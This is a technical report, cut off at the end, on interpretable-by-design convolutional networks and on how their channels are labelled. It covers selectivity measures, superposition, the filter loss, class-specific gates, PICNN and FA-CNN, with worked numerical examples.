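# Interpretable-by-design convolutional networks and the automatic labelling of their channels

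## What a channel is and what it means to label one

A convolutional neural network processes images, most often to sort them into classes such as "sparrow" or "lorry". Its layers turn the image into stacks of grids of numbers called channels, often a few dozen near the input and hundreds or thousands near the output. Training sets the weights that produce these channels, and in ordinary training nobody specifies what each channel should stand for. Some still seem to stand for something. For example, one channel has high values wherever a photograph shows a wheel, and another wherever it shows fur. Researchers have developed methods that name channels automatically, and have also built networks whose channels are meant to be easy to name. Whether a name is right depends on what one means by it.

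### From filter to class score

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total by zero. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again, until the filter has covered the whole image. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

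f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch at position (i, j), w_k holds the weights of filter number k, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding. (Most networks also add a constant to the total before the negative values go.) The output of one filter over the whole image is a channel, and the grid of values that the channel takes on one particular image is its feature map.

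Take a 4 × 4 image of a bright bar on a dark ground, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, and a 2 × 2 filter:

```
image        filter      totals       feature map
0 1 1 0      -1  1       2  0 -2      2 0 0
0 1 1 0      -1  1       2  0 -2      2 0 0
0 1 1 0                  1  0 -1      1 0 0
0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, and the total is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. One step to the right, all four pixels are bright and the products add up to 0. At the right edge of the bar, the total is −2, which becomes 0. The channel therefore marks places where the image changes from dark to bright from left to right, and a reasonable label would be "left edge of something bright".

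A layer contains many filters, and each filter in the next layer has weights for all of their channels, so it can combine them. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector that combines wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top. The detector is in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. (The paper, like much of this literature, uses "neuron" or "unit" for what this report calls a channel.) Values in deeper layers also depend on a larger area of the image. With two layers of 2 × 2 filters, a value in the upper layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. Pooling layers make this area grow faster by shrinking the maps between convolutions, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

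After the last convolution many networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. The little map above would become 5/9, or about 0.56. In a stack of 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 values, as *Wise-SrNet* (2021) points out, the step averages 49 values per channel, and the information about where in the image they lay is lost. Lin and colleagues introduced the operation in 2013 with exactly one final channel per class, so that the mean of the channel was itself the score of the class. The more common arrangement adds a linear layer on top. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, give the score of class c as

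S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

where F_k is the pooled value of channel k and w_k^c is the weight that connects it to class c. (Their formula for F_k sums over positions instead of averaging, a constant factor that the weights can absorb.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a channel in the last convolutional layer, then, the contribution to a class is simply its pooled value times a weight, and anyone can read it off. A channel further down acts on the output through several more layers, and to learn its effect one generally has to change it and watch.

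Researchers now also apply the labelling methods to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but this report covers convolutional channels.

### Three claims in one label

Someone who writes "this channel means bird head" may be making any of three claims. The channel may respond more strongly to bird heads than to other concepts, which makes it selective. It may respond only to bird heads, which makes it monosemantic. Or the network may use the channel as evidence of a bird head, in which case the channel has a causal role in the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, combines all three in its example of a neuron for "blue". The neuron's value is large at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and altering it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things.

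One of these claims can be true of a channel when the others are false. Imagine a network that sorts photographs into birds, lorries and kettles, and suppose that channel 17 in its last convolutional layer has an average pooled value of 4.0 on photographs with a bird head, 3.5 on photographs with a lorry wheel and 0.2 on everything else. The label "bird head" is correct as a claim about selectivity, but the channel is not monosemantic, because it also responds to lorry wheels. Now suppose that the channel's weight to each of the three classes is 0.5. On a typical bird photograph, it adds 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 to every class score. If the other channels give scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, channel 17 raises them to 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent with or without the channel. Setting the channel to zero, an operation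 called ablation, would change no prediction on any image, so the label is wrong if it is taken to mean that the channel helps the network recognise birds.

Even selectivity takes some care to establish in real channels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) argues that channel 3b:379 of InceptionV1 detects curves of a certain orientation. Many of the ImageNet photographs that excite it most show clocks, so a person who saw only those images might well label it "clock". Drawings of plain curves showed that the channel responds to curves themselves, since some drove it up to 24 standard deviations above its average. *Curve Detectors* calls this a question of "causality", meaning whether the curve or something that tends to accompany it makes the channel fire, not what the rest of the network does with the channel.

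They also found that the answer depends on how strongly the channel responds. One author sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the strong responses were nearly all to curves. Strong responses are rare, however, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the channel's average output. They attributed the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the sorter had missed. This is plausible, because their later visualisations revealed faint curves in many of those images, but monosemanticity remains less firmly established than selectivity.

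*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides claims more finely, into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can recover information about the concept from the layer. The fifth is that intervening on the concept's representation changes behaviour by the claimed route, and the sixth is that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. No amount of evidence for a low-level claim is enough to establish a high-level one.

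### Measuring selectivity: IoU and AUC

Selectivity is the easiest of the three claims to test, because it requires only a record of the channel's responses to a collection of images, called the probe dataset. Two measures of selectivity are common.

Intersection over union (IoU) can be used when people have outlined the concept in each image. The researcher enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, keeps the region where it exceeds some threshold, and divides the area shared by this region and the outlined one by the total area they cover. Network Dissection, an early labelling method, works this way. If a bird's head covers 20 pixels, the active region covers 25, and they share 15, then together they cover 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 pixels, and the IoU is 15/30 = 0.5. A channel that is active over an entire image of 100 pixels would get 20/100 = 0.2, and one that is active on just five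 pixels of the beak would get 5/20 = 0.25. These two scores are similar even though the first channel is active over too large an area and the second over too small an area. All three scores also depend on the threshold.

AUC, short for area under the curve, requires labels only for which images contain the concept. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the channel more than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three images with bird heads give activations of 4.0, 3.0 and 1.0, and four without give 3.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0. The 4.0 is higher than all four activations from images without bird heads, and the 3.0 and 1.0 are each higher than three of them. The image with the bird head therefore has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83. A tied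 pair would count as half.

A high AUC is poor evidence that a channel is monosemantic. If 1,000 images lack a bird head and 20 of them show lorry wheels, the AUC for "bird head" can reach 0.98 even when every wheel excites the channel more than every bird head. AUC can rule out a bad label, but it does not always show how specific a good one should be. In *LINE* (2026), a comparison of labelling methods on the network ResNet18, the labels "great grey owl" and "bird of prey" both score 0.99 for the same channel, while "butterfly" scores 0.79.

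### Polysemanticity and superposition

Some channels in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described channel 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had a trait in common, they generated images that excite the channel as strongly as possible. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shape common to all. A channel that responds to dog heads facing any direction is not polysemantic, because a single concept covers all the cases. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) had already described a milder mixture, in which an ordinary filter in a high layer may respond to both the head and the tail of an object.

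One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has channels. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored on two neurons. Red is the pair of values (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The test for a colour multiplies each value in the current pair by the matching value in that colour's pair, adds the two products and sets a negative result to zero. When only green is present, the test for green gives 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, while the tests for red and blue each give −1/2, which is set to zero. All three colours can thus be read from two neurons, although neither neuron represents a single colour. The scheme works because the colours rarely occur together. If all three are present in equal strength, their pairs sum to (0, 0), and as Shi and colleagues observe of the same arrangement, no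 decoder can then tell whether all the colours are present or none are.

Olah and colleagues believed that InceptionV1 does something similar. The channel that detects cars by their wheels and windows responds mostly to cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect dogs. They argued that this saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph.

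Polysemantic channels do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample that starts with two concepts, each stored along its own neuron's direction. Rotating both concepts' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts, yet there are no more concepts than neurons and the directions are still at right angles. They also cite work in which a network's random starting weights produced polysemantic neurons even when the network had more neurons than it needed. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

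Either way, a label on a single channel becomes doubtful. A polysemantic channel's label may be true but badly incomplete. If cat faces and car fronts are equally common and excite the channel equally, "cat face" is wrong for half of the responses. Connections between layers also become harder to interpret, since a connection between two channels with five meanings each is, by Olah and colleagues' count, effectively 25 connections. Under superposition, a channel may carry only a share of the concept its label names, so that removing the channel leaves most of the concept in place, and some concepts will have no channel of their own to label. Partly for this reason, much work on language models has moved from single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

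### Interpretable by design, or explained after training

Olah and colleagues saw two ways to deal with mixed channels. One was to "unfold" a finished network so that each mixed channel becomes several pure ones, as does a 2025 method listed in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). The other was to train networks in which the mixing never arises.

The choice between them reflects a division across the whole field. *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), a framework for convolutional networks, calls a method post-hoc if it adds the means of interpretation after training, and calls a network interpretable by design if its designers build them in beforehand. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls the same two categories "passive" and "active". Explanation after training works on any existing network and doesn't change its accuracy. However,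 according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a separate explainer may not capture how the network reaches its output.

Designers can try to make a network's channels interpretable through its wiring or its training objective. Lin and colleagues gave each class its own final channel, while Zhang and co-workers added a term to the loss that pushes each filter towards a single object part. Neither approach guarantees a correct label. Ji and colleagues warn that, without explicit constraints, the parts of a network that are supposed to be readable may still encode spurious correlations. Zhang and Zhu describe a face-attribute network whose score for "lipstick" barely changed when the mouth was masked or replaced with a different one, because the network was relying on other parts of the face, such as the eyes. If one channel had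 been wired to that class, its causal role would have been known from the start, but "lipstick" would still have been the wrong label for what the channel responds to.

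## Training filters to respond to one object part or one class

Researchers have added terms to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, to influence what a channel responds to. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed one such term, the filter loss, which later researchers have often used for comparison. It pushes each filter in the top layers towards one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat, without part labels in the training images. Other researchers have tried to make each filter respond only to one whole class, such as cats.

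### Templates and masks

The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates, which are grids of the same size that describe ideal maps. A map of n × n positions has n² positive templates, one for each place where the part might appear, and one negative template for images without the part. At position (i, j), the positive template for a part at position μ has the value

t_ij = τ · max(1 − β‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ / n, −1)

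where ‖[i, j] − μ‖₁ is the number of steps along rows and columns from one position to the other. The constant β controls how fast the values fall with distance, and τ is a small scaling factor. Zhang and colleagues used β = 4 and τ = 0.5/n². The negative template has the value −τ everywhere.

On a 5 × 5 map, the template for a part in the centre looks like this, in units of τ:

```
-1.0  -1.0  -0.6  -1.0  -1.0
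-1.0  -0.6   0.2  -0.6  -1.0
-0.6   0.2   1.0   0.2  -0.6
-1.0  -0.6   0.2  -0.6  -1.0
-1.0  -1.0  -0.6  -1.0  -1.0
```

The fit between a feature map and a template is the sum of their position-by-position products. Under the central template, a map with a 10 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has a fit of 10τ, or 0.2 with τ = 0.02. If the same map also has an 8 in one corner, the fit drops to 10τ − 8τ = 2τ, or 0.04. The likelihood of a map under a template is proportional to the exponential of the fit, so the map with one peak is e^0.16, or about 1.17, times as likely under the central template as the map with two. Under the negative template, the two maps have fits of −0.2 and −0.36, both lower than the fit of 0 for a map of zeros.

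The templates also serve as masks in the forward pass. The network finds the highest value in a feature map, multiplies the map by the positive template for that position, and sets negative results to zero. In the example, the centre becomes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 in both maps, and the corner becomes 8 × (−0.02), which is negative and is set to 0. The two maps are now identical, so the layers above receive no trace of the second peak. On a 14 × 14 map, the mask lets through a diamond of 25 positions out of 196. The network applies a positive mask even to images that lack the part, because at test time it has not yet predicted the class.

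### The loss and its two entropies

The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and templates, that is, of how much a map reveals about which template it belongs to:

Loss_f = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Here x runs over the filter's feature maps and T over the templates. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, every template has the same prior probability p(T), which on a 5 × 5 map is 1/26. They then showed that the loss can be rewritten as

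Loss_f = −H(T) + H(T′|X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺|X = x)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, T⁺ is the set of positive templates, and T′ records only whether the template is positive or negative. Since H(T) is constant, training can reduce the loss only through the other two terms.

H(T′|X), the inter-category entropy, measures the uncertainty that remains, after seeing the feature map, about whether the image belongs to the filter's category. It is 1 bit at even odds and 0.08 bits at odds of 99 to 1. The last term, the spatial entropy, measures the uncertainty about where the part is. It is 4.6 bits if all 25 positions are equally plausible, 1 bit if only two are, and zero if the position is certain. The ideal filter therefore has one clear peak on images of its own category and stays at zero on all others.

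The algorithm assigns each filter a category automatically. It sums the filter's feature map on every training image, averages these sums within each category, and picks the category with the highest average. The filter loss then pushes the filter towards the template at its current peak for images from this category, and towards the negative template for all other images. This loss is added to the ordinary classification loss with a small weight. The method uses class labels but no labels for parts such as heads or legs, so a filter can learn to respond to any part that produces a compact peak.

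This loss penalizes some good concepts. Most animal faces show two eyes, so a filter for "eye" would have two peaks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate filters could represent the left and right eyes, and they assume that shapes repeated across an object are more likely to be textures than parts. A filter for the eyes of both cats and dogs would also have a high inter-category entropy.

### Results on animal photographs

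Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. In each network, they applied the loss and the mask to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer added above it. They loaded weights pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on animal photographs from three collections with annotated parts. They trained some networks to distinguish one animal from everything else (single-category classification) and others to distinguish several animals from each other (multi-category classification).

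Their first measure, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection. For each filter, they kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations, projected them onto the image, and counted a match when the IoU with a part exceeded 0.2. Two regions of equal size reach 0.2 when they share a third of their area. A filter's score is the share of images on which it matches the part it matches most often. For single-category VGG-16 networks on the Pascal VOC Part collection, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Across four networks and six animals, it rose in every case but one of 24, VGG-S on sheep.

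The second measure, location instability, uses only the position of the highest activation in the feature map. It is the standard deviation of the distance from this position to a landmark, such as the animal's head, over the 100 images that excite the filter most. The distance is expressed as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and the result is averaged over filters and landmarks. The reasoning is that a filter that always marks the shoulder should stay at about the same distance from the head. On the 30 categories of the ILSVRC Animal-Part collection, VGG-16's location instability fell from 0.144 to 0.085, or from about 46 pixels to 27 on a 224 × 224 image.

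In single-category classification on Pascal VOC, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66 to 95.39 per cent, which more than tripled the error rate. In multi-category classification with softmax, its accuracy rose from 89.71 to 91.60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. However, the modified network also had an extra layer, and they did not compare its multi-category accuracy with that of an ordinary network with the same extra layer.

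### A stable place is not yet a meaning

A longer journal version, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, does make this comparison for location instability, and on Pascal VOC it also separates the mask from the loss. These are the averages for single-category VGG-16 networks:

| Version of VGG-16 | Pascal VOC | Animal-Part | CUB200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
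| Original | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary extra layer | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.097 |
| Extra layer and mask, no filter loss | 0.094 | – | – |
| Extra layer, mask and filter loss | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.076 |

The extra layer alone accounts for about two fifths of the improvement on Animal-Part and two thirds of it on the birds. On Pascal VOC, the mask accounts for nearly all of the remaining improvement, and the filter loss adds nothing. In the other three networks, the loss improves the figure by at most 0.002.

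The loss had a clearer effect on the lower of the two modified layers, where the mask alone reduced instability from 0.139 to 0.134 and the mask and loss together reduced it to 0.126. The loss also made the maps more compact. In VGG-16 trained with the loss, 57 per cent of the activation before masking fell inside the window that the mask would let through, compared with 37 per cent in a network trained with the mask alone. The filters also became more specific to one category. In the multi-category network with softmax, the average peak was 21 times as high on a filter's own category as on the others when the loss was used, and 11 times as high without it.

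It is less clear that each peak has a meaning, because compactness also improves the scores on the two measures. Location instability uses a single position from each map, so a filter for "eye" whose highest value switched between the left and right eye would look unstable even though its label was correct. A filter could also be stable without marking any part. The researchers cropped the animals to their bounding boxes, and if heads tend to lie in similar places in such crops, a filter that always peaked in the middle of the frame would score well. The measure also uses distance without direction, so a peak to the left of the head in one photograph and equally far below it in the next counts as perfectly stable relative to the head, though averaging over several landmarks makes such a shift more likely to affect the score.

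Part interpretability is closer to what a label requires, since it compares the filter with outlined parts. But Zhang and colleagues computed it on masked feature maps. The mask removes scattered activations that would otherwise enlarge the active region and lower the IoU, so some of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 may come from the masking rather than a change in what the filter detects. A filter may also match several parts of the same image, but only the best match counts towards its score.

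Two further results in the journal version give more direct evidence that the filters are meaningful. When the researchers named the filters by hand, they assigned 56 per cent of the cat network's filters to the eyes and 33 per cent to the nose and mouth. In the bird network, the largest group, 37 per cent, belonged to the torso. They also tried to tell birds from random images using only one filter's highest activation. The average filter was right 82.4 per cent of the time in the modified VGG-16 and 72.1 per cent in the ordinary one. This is good evidence that the filters are selective for birds, but it doesn't show that they are selective for a particular part of a bird.

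Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their filters have no obvious name, and they describe evaluating filters as an open problem. A filter may cover the head and neck together, or the place where the torso meets the tail. The loss also does not label the filters. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas point out that what the filters mean still has to be checked with Network Dissection, and that the layers below remain as opaque as before.

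Neither version of the work covers residual networks, a common design in which skip connections add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones. Both say this is because a single feature map in such a network contains patterns from different filters. Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, later tried the filter loss on a residual network in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). It reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 in single-category classification on Pascal VOC from 97.77 to 93.30 per cent.

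### Filters grouped by shared regions

Shen and colleagues' main purpose was to replace the filter loss. They objected that it can only represent parts that fill a roughly ball-shaped area, which follows from the diamond-shaped templates. Their compositional networks have no templates. Training sorts the filters of a layer into groups, and rewards filters for having similar feature maps to others in their group and different ones from the rest:

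Loss = −Σ_k [ Σ_{i,j∈A_k} s_ij / Σ_{i∈A_k, j∈Ω} s_ij ]

A_k is the kth group of filters, Ω is the set of all filters, and s_ij is one plus the correlation between the feature maps of filters i and j over the training images.

For example, four filters might form two groups of two, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between groups. Similarity is the correlation plus 1, so the similarities within one group, including each filter's similarity to itself, add up to 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The similarities between this group's filters and all four filters add up to 7.6 + 4 = 11.6, which gives a ratio of 7.6/11.6 = 0.66. If training lowers the correlation between groups to −0.5, the ratio rises to 7.6/9.6 = 0.79 and the loss falls. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the filters with a standard clustering method. When the network sorts images into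 several categories, a second loss applies the same kind of ratio to images, so that images of one category activate similar groups.

This loss does not prescribe a shape, so a group of channels can come to respond to a wing or to the sky behind it. A label would then naturally apply to the group rather than to a single channel.

Shen and colleagues measured how each filter's active pixels divide among annotated concepts such as head, torso, legs and background. They call the entropy of these shares "inconsistency". A filter with 80 per cent of its active pixels on heads and 20 per cent on torsos scores 0.50, and one spread evenly over four concepts scores 1.39. They also measured "diversity", the share of the image that the filters cover, because consistency is easier with small active regions. At equal diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks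 and those trained with the filter loss. Ordinary networks scored about as badly as feature maps shuffled between images.

However, the measure treats the background as a single concept, so a filter that responded to sky, grass and fences would count as perfectly consistent. This weakness matters for networks whose filters can represent the background.

In single-category classification on Pascal VOC, compositional training lowered accuracy less than the filter loss did. With it, VGG-16 reached 97.12 per cent and ResNet-18 reached 96.90 per cent. On the multi-category task, the compositionally trained VGG-16 reached 87.51 per cent, below both the ordinary network and the one trained with the filter loss.

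*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) describes a related loss for all layers of a network, whereas Zhang and colleagues considered theirs suitable only for high layers. The researchers assign filters to groups of equal size in advance and train the filters in each group to be active in largely overlapping, connected regions. Some filters can be left ungrouped, which loosens the constraint.

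### Class-specific gates

A filter that responds to one class is easier to train for than one that responds to one part, because the training data already contain the classes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, gave each pair of filter and class a gate, a number between 0 and 1. During part of the training, the network multiplies every feature map in the last convolutional layer by the filter's gate for the image's true class. If the image shows a plane, only filters with an open gate for planes can contribute to the answer. The full loss is

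L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss; y is the true class; and ŷ and ŷ_G are the predictions without and with the gates. G is the table of gates, ‖G‖₁ is their sum, and d penalises a sum above the limit g. Each filter must have at least one fully open gate, so the penalty leaves most filters with one or a few classes. Training alternates between the gated and ungated predictions in different passes through the data, because the gated path blocks most channels and its gradient would otherwise be too weak. After training, the network runs without gates.

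Liang and colleagues measured the outcome with a mutual information score (MIS). For each filter, they calculated how much information its pooled value gives about whether an image belongs to each class, kept the highest result, and averaged these results over all filters. On CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten equally common classes, a layer of perfect class detectors would score 0.325. The gates raised the score of a ResNet20 from 0.112 to 0.160 and left accuracy at about 92 per cent.

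They also tested the filters' causal role by removing those whose gate for planes was above 0.5, after which the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters with the highest average activation on planes. The gates had thus concentrated the evidence for a class in a known set of filters, which ordinary training does not do.

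Each filter now has a class as its label, but a filter labelled "plane" might be responding to blue sky. In Liang and colleagues' localisation test, which used a network trained on six animals from Pascal VOC, the active region of a single filter overlapped with the cat in the picture at an average IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training. This makes it less likely that the filters respond mainly to the background, but the test does not show which feature of the cat matters. Shen and colleagues similarly objected that class-specific filters cannot represent anything as fine as an object part.

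### PICNN and the test of removing filters

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PICNN*, replaced the gates with probabilities. In their networks, the same classifier makes two predictions for each training image. For one it receives all the feature maps, and for the other it receives only those of filters drawn for the image's class. Filter i takes part in the draw for class y with a learned probability p_{y,i}. The loss is

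L = L_dis + λL_int

where L_dis is the classification loss with all filters, L_int is the loss with the drawn filters only, and λ is 2.

A random draw has no gradient, so training cannot adjust the probabilities directly. Guo and colleagues therefore write the result of the draw as p + η, where p is the probability and η is the number that brings it up to 1 or down to 0. They treat η as a constant, so the gradient passes to p.

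When Guo and colleagues used the true label to select which filters took part, L_int quickly fell to zero because the selection revealed the label. If a certain set of filters is active only when the label is "cat", the classifier can learn to answer "cat" whenever that set is active, whatever the filters respond to. They now select the filters with a class sampled from the network's own prediction. Liang and colleagues' gates use the true label, so the same shortcut was available to their network during training.

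For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues compared accuracy with all filters, with only the filters assigned to one class, and with all filters except those:

| Training method | All filters | Class's filters only | Without class's filters | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random assignment | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 0.191 |
| Class-specific gates | 83.0% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |
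| PICNN with Gumbel-softmax | 95.0% | 94.6% | 91.0% | 0.240 |

PICNN keeps almost all of the ordinary network's accuracy and depends heavily on the assigned filters. Some caution is warranted about the 94.8 per cent, because if the network's prediction selects the filters at test time as it does in training, the selection may still contain part of the answer.

The gates did much worse here than in Liang and colleagues' own experiments. They lowered accuracy by twelve points, and the filters were less class-specific than those of the ordinary network. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the gates' benefit depends on those choices. On the six animals from Pascal VOC, the gates preserved accuracy but again lowered the MIS, from 0.203 to 0.148. Guo and colleagues also trained a compositional network on these animals,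 which reached 75.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.2 for the ordinary network.

The bottom row of the table shows a variant that assigns filters with Gumbel-softmax, a common way of approximating a discrete choice. Its MIS and its accuracy with only the class's filters are almost the same as PICNN's. Yet it still classifies 91.0 per cent of images correctly without those filters, so the remaining filters must carry nearly all the information needed for classification. Two networks can therefore have similar MIS but differ greatly in how much they depend on the filters assigned to a class.

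PICNN does not always achieve this dependence. On the Pascal VOC animals, the PICNN version of ResNet-18 kept 63.9 per cent accuracy without the relevant filters, whereas guessing among the six classes would give about 17 per cent. The PICNN version of DenseNet-121 kept 76.3 per cent, more than the ordinary version's 71.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues suspect that the network's dense connections bring too many low-level patterns into the last layer for its filters to separate neatly by class.

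### More classes than filters can serve

All of these methods have trouble with many classes. Zhang and colleagues warned that a layer whose filters each belong to one category would have only a few filters per category, and Shen and colleagues restricted their multi-category experiments to six animals for the same reason. PICNN reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 75.5 to 72.4 per cent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and from 61.9 to 55.5 per cent on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The gates let similar classes share filters, which should help, but the accuracy of ResNet-18 still fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent on ImageNet, where 512 filters were shared among 1,000 classes. The filter loss and the mask also assume that each image contains a single object, which is true of cropped images of animals but not of most photographs.

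Ji and colleagues still cited the gates in 2025 as a remedy for filters that respond to several classes, but other recent work avoids a special training loss. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) splits mixed channels after training, and *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) relies on the network's architecture.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves filters responding to more than one class and changes only how they are chosen. The researchers tried to steer a network's predictions towards a class by amplifying the filters associated with it. One filter had a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, and amplifying such filters to change a prediction from dog to cat sometimes increased the network's confidence in dog. They then used each filter only for the class to which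 it responds most strongly, much as Zhang and colleagues assign categories during training, and the success rate rose from 58.9 to 76.3 per cent.

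## Wiring that ties channels to classes

A loss can push a network towards a property without guaranteeing it, as PICNN's results with DenseNet-121 showed. A property that follows from the wiring holds whatever weights training produces. In FA-CNN, each channel of the last layer counts towards only one class. In QPM, each class score is the sum of a few channels that several classes share. In B-cos networks, one can trace the value of any channel exactly back to the pixels. In all three, training still determines which visible thing a channel responds to.

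### FA-CNN: a block of channels for each class

In most networks, channel 17 of one layer has no particular relation to channel 17 of the next, because every filter combines all the channels of the layer below. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, March 2026) presents FA-CNN (Feature-Align CNN), which keeps the channels in the same order from the first layer to the class scores.

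The skip connections of a residual network already go some way towards this, but a layer's own output F(X) can be so large that it swamps the maps X from the layer below. FA-CNN therefore uses a "dampened skip connection":

X_L = max((1 − β) X_{L−1} + β tanh(F(X_{L−1})), 0), with β = 1/L

X_L is the set of feature maps after layer L, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output of layer 2 is half old values and half new ones, while the output of layer 24 is 23/24 old and 1/24 new. If we ignore the step that sets negative values to zero, each channel is the average of what all the layers so far have contributed to it.

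The last layer assigns each class its own block of channels, with 20 channels per class for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and six per class for datasets of 100 classes. A class's score is the average of its block over all channels and positions, divided by the sum of these averages over all classes. No learned weights come after the last convolution. Raising a channel in the "stork" block can therefore only raise the stork's share of the total and lower the other classes' shares, so this part of the channel's causal role is known before training.

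Farvardin and Chapman's first theorem relates these blocks to Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing a heat map of the regions that support a class. For each channel k, Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score Y_c would rise if the channel's values rose slightly, averaged over the Z positions of the map:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂Y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k is the channel's feature map. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its α, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero:

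M_c(i, j) = max(Σ_k α_k^c A_k(i, j), 0)

In FA-CNN, Y_c is an average, so every value in the block of class c has the same positive effect on it and every value outside the block has none. The α are equal within the block and zero elsewhere, and the feature maps contain no negative values. The heat map is therefore just the average of the block's maps. If a class has two channels, with values of 0.6 and 0.2 at some position, the heat map has 0.4 there. (The paper gives the derivative as 1/R for a block of R channels. Averaging over positions makes it 1/(RZ), which changes the brightness of the heat map but not its pattern.)

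The theorem is correct, but a similar result holds for any network with global average pooling and one linear layer. The α in such a network are proportional to the class's weights, so computing Grad-CAM's map doesn't require gradients. Lin and colleagues' 2013 design, which has one final channel per class, amounts to FA-CNN's head with one channel per block.

The second theorem concerns depth. In a network of N layers, Farvardin and Chapman shrink all maps to a common size and multiply those of layer L by L/N. They prove that a value in these rescaled maps changes by at most 1/N from one layer to the next. Apart from the shrinking, the proof is short. Multiplying the equation for the dampened skip connection by L/N gives

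S_L = max(S_{L−1} + tanh(F(X_{L−1}))/N, 0)

where S_L is the rescaled map, and tanh never goes beyond −1 or 1. Suppose a channel in a 24-layer network has a value of 0.60 after layer 11, and layer 12 contributes −1, the lower limit. The new value is 11/12 × 0.60 − 1/12 = 0.47. After rescaling, the fall is from 0.275 to 0.233, which is 1/24.

Without rescaling, the bound fails. In layer 2, where the old and new values count equally, a value can drop from almost 1 to 0. Small changes can also add up over many layers, so a channel at its highest possible value after layer 12 can reach zero by layer 24. The theorem therefore rules out sudden changes but allows a channel to stand for one thing halfway through the network and another at the end.

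For the accuracy comparison, Farvardin and Chapman trained every network from scratch with a deliberately simple recipe, and then trained the two ResNets again with the usual, stronger one:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.1% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Same layers, ordinary skips and linear head | 93.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
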